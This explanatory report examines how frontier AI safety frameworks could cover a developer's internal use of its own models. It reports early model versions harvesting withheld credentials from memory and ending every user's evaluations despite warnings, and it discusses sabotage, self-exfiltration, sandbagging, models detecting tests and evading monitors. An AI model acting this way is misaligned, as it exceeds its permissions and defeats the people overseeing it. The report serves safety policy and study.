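# Extending frontier safety framework thresholds and safeguards to internal model use

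## How safety frameworks work and where they leave internal use

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which model abilities would call for extra precautions, and what those precautions would be. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies as of December 2025. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires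 large developers to have one.

### From a threat to a decision

Most of the policies have the same basic structure. The developer starts from a threat model, which is a plausible way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that contribution would become possible. Staff test models against the threshold, and a model that reaches it must have certain safeguards before the developer goes further. A named officer or committee decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

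Biological weapons are the simplest example, and eleven of METR's twelve policies cover them in some form. One worry is a person who has a science degree but no experience with pathogens, and who fails today because they lack expert guidance. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives such a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's wording is similar, as was Anthropic's in 2025.

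The developer then has to find out whether a given model is that good. The cheaper tests put questions written with biologists to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. The more expensive ones are uplift trials, in which some participants work with the model's help and others without it. Anthropic ran an uplift trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that the company compared people using the new model with people using an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, and with people using neither. The participants got a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Refusals conceal what a model can do, so testing a version that refuses would understate the danger.

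If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to apply two kinds of safeguard. Before release, it has to put filters and refusals in place so that a novice who asks for help gets nothing useful. It also has to secure the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can train the model further to remove its refusals. In July 2025, OpenAI first deployed its safeguards for High biological and chemical risk with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate systems, to screen exchanges with Mythos Preview in real time, and it controls who can be exempted from them.

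At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on what a model's test results mean for the company's risk assessment. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades and compares developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index recommends that OpenAI abolish its leadership's power to overrule the group. It also criticizes Google DeepMind because outsiders can't tell which of its internal bodies could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

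The filters in this example are required at release. OpenAI requires such safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release, only at a second threshold, Critical. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it could run the whole production process without human involvement once connected to equipment. The biological rule therefore allows a model between High and Critical to be used inside the company for months with tightened security but without the filters. That is defensible for this particular threat, because few employees of an AI company resemble the novice in the threat model and an employer has other ways of monitoring its staff. But a rule that takes effect at release comes too late for threats that don't require an outsider. All twelve policies in METR's comparison contain safeguards for deployment,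 while eight contain conditions for stopping development.

### What counts as internal use

Internal use is the use of a model only by the organisation that built it, whether by its staff or by automated agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define "internal deployment" in nearly the same way, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Delaney and colleagues use a slightly broader definition, which also covers a publicly released model when staff have a version with more ability, broader access or weaker filters than customers get. This addition is sensible because otherwise, once a developer released a restricted version of a model, staff use of the unrestricted version would no longer count as internal use.

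Members of the public who use a chatbot get a finished model behind filters, and it can access only what they connect it to. Inside the company, each of these can be different. Researchers use helpful-only versions, for the testing described above among other things. Agents may have permissions over the developer's code, training machines, security controls and the weights themselves. The model may also do AI research, and so help build its own successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls such work "privileged tasks", a category that includes generating training data, evaluating models and safety research as well as engineering. A mistake in a customer's spreadsheet mostly stays there, but a flaw in training data can pass to the next model, which may then take over part of the checking.

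The period of purely internal use varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. Outside evaluators are known to have tested GPT-5 for three weeks before its 2025 launch, though OpenAI may have used the model for longer. Some models may never be released, and a framework that applies only at release would never cover them. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to sell a model that speeds up AI research, since the customers would include their competitors. Stix and colleagues likewise expect developers to keep a growing number of their strongest systems internal for as long as they are in use.

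Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented case of internal use before release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave outside access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Some employees may have had the model before 24 February, so the gap is usually described as "at least six weeks". During those weeks, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

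Early signs in training had already worried Anthropic. For the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before opening a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to widespread internal use. The review checked whether the model behaved as its developers intended, to gain some assurance that it would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. The model passed, and staff came to use it broadly. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says they often gave it more latitude, with less frequent human involvement, than they had given earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The long runs on networked systems that worried Anthropic had been hard to test in advance. The one-day review therefore let through a model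 whose problems took weeks of real work to appear, which supports monitoring after the review as much as it counts against the review itself. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved.

Three risks matter during a period like this. First, someone may steal the weights. Delaney and colleagues judge that an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, so theft by an employee or by the model itself is more likely. Second, an insider may use a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse requests, to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Third, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and do harm on its own initiative. It could deliberately underperform in tests, corrupt safety research, or tamper with the training of its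 successor. Filters on dangerous questions help at most against insider misuse.

### What developers reported about their own rules

There is little evidence on what companies require before internal use, and much of it comes from one questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, covers eight developers. Five of them completed the survey (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai), while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Three questions covered "broad" internal deployment, which the institute defined as many teams in the company having access for normal use. The definition excluded access for teams testing or developing the model.

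Asked about formal rules, OpenAI pointed to its Critical threshold. It said that models at that level, or forecast to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. Asked which safeguards it required for internal use, it referred back to the same answer. Outside safety tests of the model in question finished after broad internal deployment. OpenAI did not mention that its own policy, which the index quotes elsewhere, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity.

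xAI reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment at all. It did tick two safeguards, namely filters against misuse and a restriction of helpful-only models to staff who apply with a research need, for a limited time. Z.ai ticked the same restriction, together with logs of all internal inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic ticked nothing on the list. The form it returned, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), has a comment instead, about a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. Google DeepMind left the question on safeguards blank. Only one of the five respondents chose the strictest option on formal rules, the same risk-management effort for internal as for external deployment, and two gave no answer to that question.

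In the same questionnaire, the institute asked whether companies had a written policy requiring them to notify outside authorities when a model's risk exceeds the level that would bar deployment, even if they never plan to release the model. OpenAI and xAI had no such policy. Z.ai reported a duty to notify a regulator, and Anthropic said it would notify the US government when a model required its third level of safeguards or higher.

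These answers may be unreliable, because they are self-reports on a multiple-choice form and some changed within months. In the previous edition, which Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) ticked five safeguards, including live monitoring of suspicious outputs. By November it ticked two. xAI ticked only logging in July, and in November ticked two other measures and dropped logging. Perhaps practice changed that much, but it seems likelier that the companies had no settled rule to report. The institute's search for published plans to monitor and control misaligned models during internal deployment also suggests this. It found an early sketch from Google DeepMind, conditions in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic without a matching public plan, and nothing published by the other five companies.

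In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI no longer bases its case on the Critical level. It told Future of Life Institute that internal deployment becomes a risk worth considering in its own right as models reach High cybersecurity capability. Its reasoning is that strong hacking skills remove a bottleneck for a model that tends to copy itself out or sabotage research. If the model can also work alone for long stretches, it could plausibly succeed. OpenAI said explicitly that this concern is not about misuse. The company also described a monitor that runs across all its standard internal coding agents. A frontier-class reasoning model reads each agent's full history, including its chain of thought (the working it writes out before acting), and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or company policy. This answer is much more concrete than the one from November, but OpenAI's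 outside tests still finished after broad internal use, and the institute recommends that the company reverse that order.

Google DeepMind's framework now covers internal deployment, which the institute counts as progress. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists a new compliance framework from December 2025 and a revised Responsible Scaling Policy from February 2026, so the company's survey answer describes rules it has since replaced. Meta has started to answer the survey. xAI, the only developer known to have reported no formal requirements, no longer answers it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has any now.

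The same edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all moved in the other direction, weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Reviewers on the institute's panel argued that these changes had undermined safety frameworks generally. The changes probably affect internal use more than release, because the public can see a postponed launch, but a developer can keep using a model internally after a worrying test result without telling its customers.

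### Four questions for any rule on internal use

A framework that extends capability thresholds to internal use has to specify when its requirements start and what triggers them. Starting at release is too late for a model that has already been used internally for six weeks. The requirements could instead start at the end of training, when many teams first use the model, or when agents run at large scale, but these points are far apart. A model's ability to help a novice make a weapon is a poor trigger because it says little about what the model might do with access to its developer's training systems. Other possible triggers include hacking ability, research ability and the permissions an agent holds, and each would apply to different models at different times.

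The last two questions are which safeguards to use and who judges whether a model passes. Developers can use the filters they already know how to build, or choose monitoring, limits on permissions or a written argument that the model is safe enough. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic designed the 24-hour review, carried it out and decided that the model had passed.

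## Apollo Research's proposal to extend existing frameworks to internal use

The simplest way to bring internal use under a safety framework is to apply the framework's existing thresholds and safeguards earlier. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the fullest early case for this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., April 2025). Other designs give internal use its own tier or require developers to wait a fixed time after training.

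### Why a test before release can come too late

METR's short essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made part of this argument a few months earlier, in January. It starts with consumer products. Carmakers run crash tests, toy makers check for choking hazards and makers of medical devices run clinical trials, all before sale, because the person at risk is mainly the buyer. Testing an AI model before release would likewise make sense if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But theft of the weights, misuse by an employee and sabotage by a misaligned agent can all harm the public before the model is released.

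Theft is the hardest of these to guard against after the fact. If a company finds a problem with a model, it can end the danger from use by withdrawing the model from customers or telling staff to stop using it, but someone can still steal the weights. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, argue that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them a prime target for foreign states, among others. They think the industry's current security is probably insufficient. If they are right, a developer needs better security before a training run produces a model worth stealing, and even a test on the first day of internal use would come too late for that purpose.

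METR asks developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. METR also thinks the public has a right to know what companies are building. For instance, people who know that a developer has an image generator without the usual restrictions can be suitably distrustful of photographs.

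Stix and colleagues add an economic reason to expect companies to keep their strongest systems internal, at least at first. Research talent is an AI company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do research is very valuable to its developer even before it earns revenue from customers. Keeping the model internal also hides it from competitors and regulators.

The gap Apollo Research predicted between internal and public deployment has appeared, though not quite for the reason it gave. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, notes that Claude Mythos Preview was still not publicly available four months after Anthropic's staff got it. Anthropic held the model back voluntarily after finding how good it was at hacking. This supports the forecast that strong models will spend a long time inside the company, but it is little evidence of whether developers will withhold them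 for commercial advantage.

### Privileged access and privileged application

Internal models often run with weaker safeguards than public ones. Stix and colleagues identify two further features of internal use. The first is "privileged access" to resources that customers cannot reach, such as code and infrastructure. The second is "privileged application", which means using the model above all for AI research, and more generally as a kind of virtual employee.

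A model can have privileged access without privileged application, or the reverse. An assistant that summarises meetings but can read and edit the whole code base has only privileged access. A model that suggests experiments in a chat window, with no tools, has only privileged application. An agent that debugs the next model's training run has both, the combination that worries Apollo most.

Incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview show that access alone can let a model do harm. Anthropic reports that these versions searched the working memory of other running programs and in several cases obtained things staff had deliberately withheld, including login credentials for messaging services and for the company's code. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results, and it ended all similar evaluations for every user,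 despite specific warnings to be careful. A copy of the model on a customer's machine could have done comparable damage there, but it could not have disrupted the tests Anthropic was using to judge its own models.

The concern about application is that errors and hidden aims could accumulate as each model helps to build the next, perhaps faster each time. A scheming model, which covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to work normally, could alter the training of later models, make hidden copies of itself and establish itself across the company's systems. Stix and colleagues fear that people would eventually be unable to intervene. A released model has far more users, but it normally has no such influence over the training and testing of the next one.

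Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems with internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) draws a very similar three-part contrast and points out that companies often fix a public product once its problems become visible. Companies face no comparable pressure over internal use, although decisions made there shape what the public gets later.

Release is still the riskier stage for some dangers. A model that can help a novice make a weapon is plainly more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it than when only a few thousand employees can. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that even a misaligned model would need more ability to seize control directly from inside a company than after release. It still favours intervening at the internal stage, because a model that automates AI research determines the aims of its successors. By the time a successor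 strong enough to take over is ready for release, it may be able to pass its tests by deception or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it. The claim that internal use can be riskier than release is therefore most convincing for models that do a large share of their developer's research, and much weaker for models whose only danger is misuse by malicious customers.

Apollo's report also covers a second threat, in which people inside the company use its models to gain enormous power, even by staging a coup against a government. Tests for scheming would not detect this, because the model would be doing what its users wanted. The more relevant parts of the proposal are limits on who may use the model and disclosure to people outside the company.

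### What a developer would do before giving staff access

Apollo's proposal depends on existing frameworks having elements that can be applied to internal use. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, published a month before Apollo's report, METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each element. The last column below describes what each element would mean for internal use.

| Element of a framework | Policies with it, March 2025 | Applied to internal use |
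|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | The same thresholds, checked before staff get the model |
| Set times for evaluations | 9 of 12 | An additional date, before internal access |
| Security for the weights | 11 of 12 | In place before internal use begins |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 of 12 | Limits and monitoring for staff and agents |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 of 12 | No internal access until the safeguards are ready |
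| Conditions for halting development | 7 of 12 | Little change, since these already apply before release |

Under the proposal, a developer would run the evaluations its framework already prescribes, such as those for biological weapons and hacking, before staff could use the model. Stix and colleagues also want specific evaluations for "scheming detection and control". In a typical scheming test, testers give a model a goal, let it discover that its developer wants something else, and see whether it takes an opportunity to deceive. In a control test, they assume that the model is hostile and check whether the company's monitoring and restrictions would stop it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes a similar exercise, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found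 several new vulnerabilities.

These additional tests mean the proposal does more than apply existing thresholds earlier. In METR's comparison, six of the twelve policies covered automated AI research, so those six developers could reuse an existing threshold for that threat. Only Google DeepMind's policy listed deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The other eleven companies would have had to write a new threshold for scheming.

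The next step is to decide what test result should trigger a response. For the existing threats, a model that reaches the framework's threshold triggers the safeguards, whoever its users will be. The trigger for scheming is much less clear. Apollo's summary of the report mentions "tripwires" but gives no score, and a developer could act either when a model is able to scheme without detection or only when it has shown an inclination to do so. For a model with privileged access, the first rule seems better, even though it would restrict many well-behaved models. The second depends on a deceptive model revealing itself, and a clever schemer has every reason to behave well in the test.

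The developer then puts safeguards in place by securing the weights, deciding which staff and agents may use the model, and limiting what they may use it for. Stix and colleagues propose levels of access based on need, possibly with security clearance for the most capable systems, as well as technical monitoring and human review. The developer doesn't use the model until the safeguards are ready. An internal team would enforce these rules and a separate board would supervise it. The developer would share its test results with selected staff and government agencies before internal use began.

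A model might reach the threshold for biological weapons and also be a strong programmer. If the rule applied only at release, staff throughout the company could use the model while engineers were still building the filters for customers. Under the extended rule, the company would first secure the weights and restrict the helpful-only version to the few people who need it. If the control test then showed that the model could disable its own monitoring, the company would either remove the permissions that let agents running the model do this or not run those agents at all.

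In this example, the useful safeguard is the limit on the agent's permissions, which the old framework may not include. METR defines deployment safeguards in these policies as measures against unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities, but a misaligned agent working in its developer's systems is an authorised user with a legitimate task. Developers can therefore apply their existing weight security earlier with little change, but they have to design new safeguards against misaligned agents, the threat that most concerns Apollo.

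### Pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides

Other industries already have rules for hazardous products before they are sold. Stix and colleagues look at rules in biology and chemistry, including those on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and in nuclear energy and aviation. They find three recurring features: risk assessment with matching restrictions, disclosure of safety-critical information, and limits on who inside the organisation may handle the material. METR makes the same comparison more briefly, using pathogen research and nuclear technology.

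Pathogens are the closest match. In the United States, a laboratory generally has to register with the government before working with a listed dangerous agent, and the staff who handle it have to pass a security check. These requirements apply to possession itself, whether or not the laboratory intends to sell anything. This fits the argument about theft well, since stored pathogens and stored model weights are both dangerous if stolen, even when nobody is using them.

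The chemical rules give more mixed support. US law requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts to manufacture a new chemical, but exempts small quantities made only for research and development under expert supervision. An AI company could argue that its internal use is also research and should be exempt too, but a model that the whole company uses and that runs as thousands of agents is hardly comparable to a small, supervised quantity of a chemical. Pesticide law also takes account of scale, because researchers generally need a permit for field trials of an unregistered product on more than ten acres. Both comparisons favour a rule that permits small experiments and applies once use becomes broad, which is similar to METR's line at "widespread" internal use.

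The analogy fails in two ways that matter for the design. Regulators can list a pathogen in advance because they know what it does, whereas a developer learns what a new model can do largely by running it, so someone has to handle the model before anyone can classify it. And in these industries a government agency sets and enforces the rules, while an extended framework would leave the developer to test its own model and approve its own safeguards. The comparison is therefore good evidence that duties before sale are normal and workable, but it does little to show that a voluntary framework is enough to enforce them.

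### Costs, weak tests and the need to use the model

A company in a race could obviously object that testing before internal use makes its researchers wait for their best tool. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long they might wait, and it was short compared with the six weeks of internal use that followed. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training, as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. It first kept Mythos Preview out of its agent tools for a day while a small group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The group looked for deliberate underperformance in tests, tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and reran a week of real coding requests from staff.

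But the review took little time partly because it was shallow. In a later retrospective, Anthropic found that the short window had led testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. A thorough test would take longer, and developers may have to repeat it for several important checkpoints of one model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that developers publish new benchmark scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The 90-day limit would not have applied during the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any new scores in that period would have depended on what the company counted as a major update. A workable rule probably needs to define that term and require a full test for large changes and a short one for the rest.

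A more serious difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that its rate rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. Some models searched for the scripts that would grade them. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, so ordinary tests had been making the models look safer than they were. Hobbhahn, who co-authored Apollo's 2025 report, has therefore acknowledged a weakness in the tests on which its proposal relies.

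Within a year of the report, Apollo ran into this problem in one of its own assessments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to which Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. With Mythos Preview, such suspicions were harder to detect from the model's words alone. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering the possibility of a test without saying so. Anthropic considers that rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model.

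Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only a model's outputs can no longer assess deception properly and need to examine what happens inside the model. Anthropic did some of this in its 24-hour review, which included a version of the behavioural audit with the model's awareness of tests suppressed. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends standard access for outside evaluators, along with stronger safeguards after deployment in case the tests miss something. The same caution seems right for internal use, because passing a scheming test is only weak evidence of safety, even though failing one is strong evidence of a problem. A pass shouldn't by itself justify giving a model wider permissions. Control tests are less vulnerable to this problem because people can play the hostile model, so the result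 doesn't depend on the real model being sincere.

Even a perfect test for scheming would not have prevented the incidents involving Mythos Preview, because the model would have correctly passed. Anthropic is fairly confident that it was trying to complete its tasks by reckless means and had no hidden goal. It looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on measures of its inclinations, but it was more capable, and staff gave it a wider range of work. An extended framework therefore needs a trigger for reckless behaviour in systems with privileged access as well as one for deception.

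Finally, a developer may have to use a model widely to discover what is wrong with it. In its monitoring of internal use, Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or one in 10,000. Its standard audit has 2,300 sessions. If a behaviour had a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each session, independently of the others, an audit of that size would have about a 21% chance (1 − 0.9999^2300) of encountering it at least once. Real audits do better because they aim at situations likely to cause trouble, and one session contains many completions. Even so, Anthropic says that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of work in a whole company.

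*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use may help developers assess alignment, but favors using models in lower-stakes settings before they do AI research. It even proposes releasing models publicly first if they are close to automating that research. This would expose problems quickly, but it would also give everyone a dangerous model when its developer knows least about it, so it is hard to combine with thresholds for biological weapons. Starting with low-stakes work inside the company is easier to reconcile with Apollo's levels of access. Staff could use a new model for ordinary tasks under close monitoring, give it no credentials or connection to training systems at first, and extend its permissions as evidence accumulates. Some problems would still appear only once the model had real access, which is a reason to extend permissions slowly and keep monitoring afterwards.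 Anthropic considers its own review worthwhile despite what the first one missed, and will repeat it for future models, with trial runs on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside the agent software its staff use.

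## Google DeepMind's rule for high-risk internal deployment

Google DeepMind applies only some of its framework's thresholds to internal use, whereas Apollo Research would apply all of a framework's thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs safeguards against that misuse only when Google makes it available outside the company. If a model has greatly accelerated AI research, Google must also have safeguards in place before some kinds of internal use. Google published this version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, and it is the newest on Google DeepMind's public list.

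### Which thresholds apply inside the company

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. Three cover misuse: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do. Two more cover machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level once it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 introduced two lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe".

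Once a model crosses a threshold, Google has to secure its weights whether or not it plans a release. Deployment safeguards, which Google calls "mitigations", limit the harm from using the model. The rule for these depends on which threshold the model has crossed.

| Threshold | Before external deployment | Before high-risk internal deployment | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Safeguards and a safety case | No deployment safeguards | Level 2+ |
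| Weapons, lower (tracked) level | Safeguards | No deployment safeguards | No fixed level |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Safeguards, or evidence that harmful inclinations are very unlikely | The same | No fixed level |
| Research acceleration | Safeguards and a safety case | The same | Level 3 |
| Research automation | Safeguards and a safety case | The same | Level 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organisation. Google created Level 2+ by extending RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. These include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and reviews of training data for tampering. Level 3 adds measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own. But Google can use less than the recommended level if its security matches that of other developers' similar models, so a competitor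 with poor security could lower the standard Google has to meet.

When a model has passed one of the research thresholds, staff first develop safeguards and test them for both internal and external use. They then assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. High-risk internal use can begin only after "the appropriate governance function" at Google has accepted the safety case. Google can keep developing the model during this process, because the rule on deployment safeguards exempts "further development". Google may revise the assessment later, for instance after an incident.

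Google first extended its framework to internal use in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gave two reasons for concern about misalignment at the research thresholds: a model that capable might take harmful action without being directed to, and the company would probably build it into its own AI development. Both reasons apply even if the model has no customers. Google briefly justifies treating misuse differently by saying that the deployments that could lead to severe harm are different.

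### Misuse safeguards against three adversaries

That justification largely holds for the usual misuse safeguards. They work best against an outside attacker with a customer's account, less well against a malicious employee, and hardly at all against a misaligned agent that does AI research.

If a customer asks for help with a pathogen, the model refuses, and the customer has to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its safety training. A malicious employee may not need one, because some staff use helpful-only versions, which are trained without refusals. A misaligned agent can do harm during a legitimate task, when there is no dangerous request to refuse. For example, a researcher might ask it to clean up some training data, and it might introduce a flaw. Refusals also depend on the model's own behaviour, so they offer little protection when the model itself may be misaligned.

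Input and output filters are separate from the model, so they still work when the model itself would comply with a harmful request. They would block an employee's question about pathogens as well as a customer's, provided the company runs them on internal traffic and the employee has no exemption. However, the staff who test the model's knowledge of biology need exemptions, and they may also be the people best able to misuse it. A filter for dangerous biology also would not detect an agent changing a few lines of code so that a monitor skips certain files. A developer could check the same inputs and outputs for sabotage, but would have to build and test a monitor for that purpose.

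Banning an account stops an outside attacker only until they open another, so developers combine bans with identity checks. An employer already knows who its employees are and can revoke their access permanently, but only after noticing the misuse, and an employee might need just one session to do harm. Banning an account does little to stop a misaligned agent, because thousands of agents may run on the same weights under many employees' accounts, and all of them could have the same misaligned aim. The company would have to withdraw the model from a whole class of work, which would hurt it much more than losing a customer.

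Google used staged release for Gemini 4 Argon. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld the model from the general public for the time being. A select group of cyber defenders got it first through Google's Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). This keeps a strong hacking model away from most attackers while defenders look for flaws to fix. It does not protect against a malicious employee, who had access before the first stage, or a research agent, which may already have been at work for weeks. Staged release can even prolong the period when a model is used mainly inside the company. Stages inside the company can help, as in Apollo's levels of access, but they have to limit what the agent may do as well as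 how many people may use it.

### Safeguards for insiders and research agents

For models past the research thresholds, Google lists other measures: limits on what the model can do, monitoring with a way to escalate problems, audits, and alignment training. Several of these would also help against a malicious employee, who, like the model, has legitimate access.

Limited permissions are the most dependable of these safeguards because they work even when no one knows what the employee or agent intends. An agent that cleans up data doesn't need to edit the monitor that watches it, and an engineer working on a product rarely needs the helpful-only model. But a research agent is valuable largely because it can change code and launch experiments without asking, so withholding permissions makes it less useful.

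Logs let staff reconstruct what an employee or agent did, provided that neither can alter the logs and that someone reads them. Fear of dismissal may deter an employee who knows about the logs, but it does not apply to a misaligned agent, although the agent may behave well while it expects someone to check. With agents, logs are useful mainly because they let staff discover harm early enough to undo it.

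Change review requires a second person or system to approve an edit before it takes effect. This is ordinary practice in software companies, and it makes it harder for a lone employee or agent to tamper with training code. It becomes less reliable as agents write more of the code, because people can't read all of it and an automated reviewer built on the same model may have the same flaws as the agent that wrote it. Reserving careful human review for a short list of sensitive places, such as the monitors, the security systems and the rules that select training data, would probably be more effective.

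Evidence about a model's aims helps only against risks from the agent itself. The nearest equivalent for an employee is a background check. Google considers a model's "propensities" (its inclinations) and past incidents when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Very good evidence about aims would in principle allow a developer to relax the other safeguards, but evaluation awareness weakens that evidence, and even good evidence would not rule out recklessness like that of the early Mythos Preview versions. Logs, review and limits on permissions also help against recklessness, so evidence about aims should supplement them, not replace them.

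### Tracked Capability Levels as an earlier trigger

A model might be able to sabotage its developer's work well before it could replace a whole research team. The threshold for stealth and situational awareness, one of the two Tracked Capability Levels, is meant to identify such a model. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when it has enough of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

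Covert sabotage requires both situational awareness and stealth. A model without situational awareness can't identify when it could act unobserved, and it would probably get caught without stealth. If a model clearly lacks either ability, Google can argue that it doesn't pose this danger, even if it is misaligned. Once a model passes the threshold, Google can no longer make that argument and has to assess the risk of misalignment periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, Google has to add safeguards, and it gives the example of monitoring the model's chain of thought in high-risk deployments.

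This trigger is less demanding as well as earlier, since it requires no safety case and no fixed level of security. The other tracked level, which covers weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, is also less demanding than the main weapons threshold, but because it concerns misuse, it requires no deployment safeguards for internal use. Google's older "alert thresholds" warn that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next assessment, whereas a tracked level has its own requirements.

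Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used nearly the same definition of stealth and situational awareness for the first of two levels of "instrumental reasoning". Google called those levels illustrative and attached no conditions for accepting the risk. Turning the first into a working threshold was a real improvement, but version 3.1 has no equivalent of the second. That level applied when Google could no longer detect or rule out a model's ability to undermine human control, even by monitoring outputs such as its written reasoning. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes plans to treat Google's internal agents as potential insider threats and to strengthen detection as models learn to hide their reasoning. But the framework itself no longer has a threshold for when reading a model's chain of thought stops being an adequate safeguard.

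The new threshold also has an exception that lets Google accept a model past it without reducing the risk further if Google judges the model "very unlikely" to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. But a model at this level is, by definition, good at working out its situation and getting round oversight, which are the abilities it would need to recognise a test of its inclinations and behave well during it. This makes the evidence for the exception harder to trust. It would be safer if Google also required a control test.

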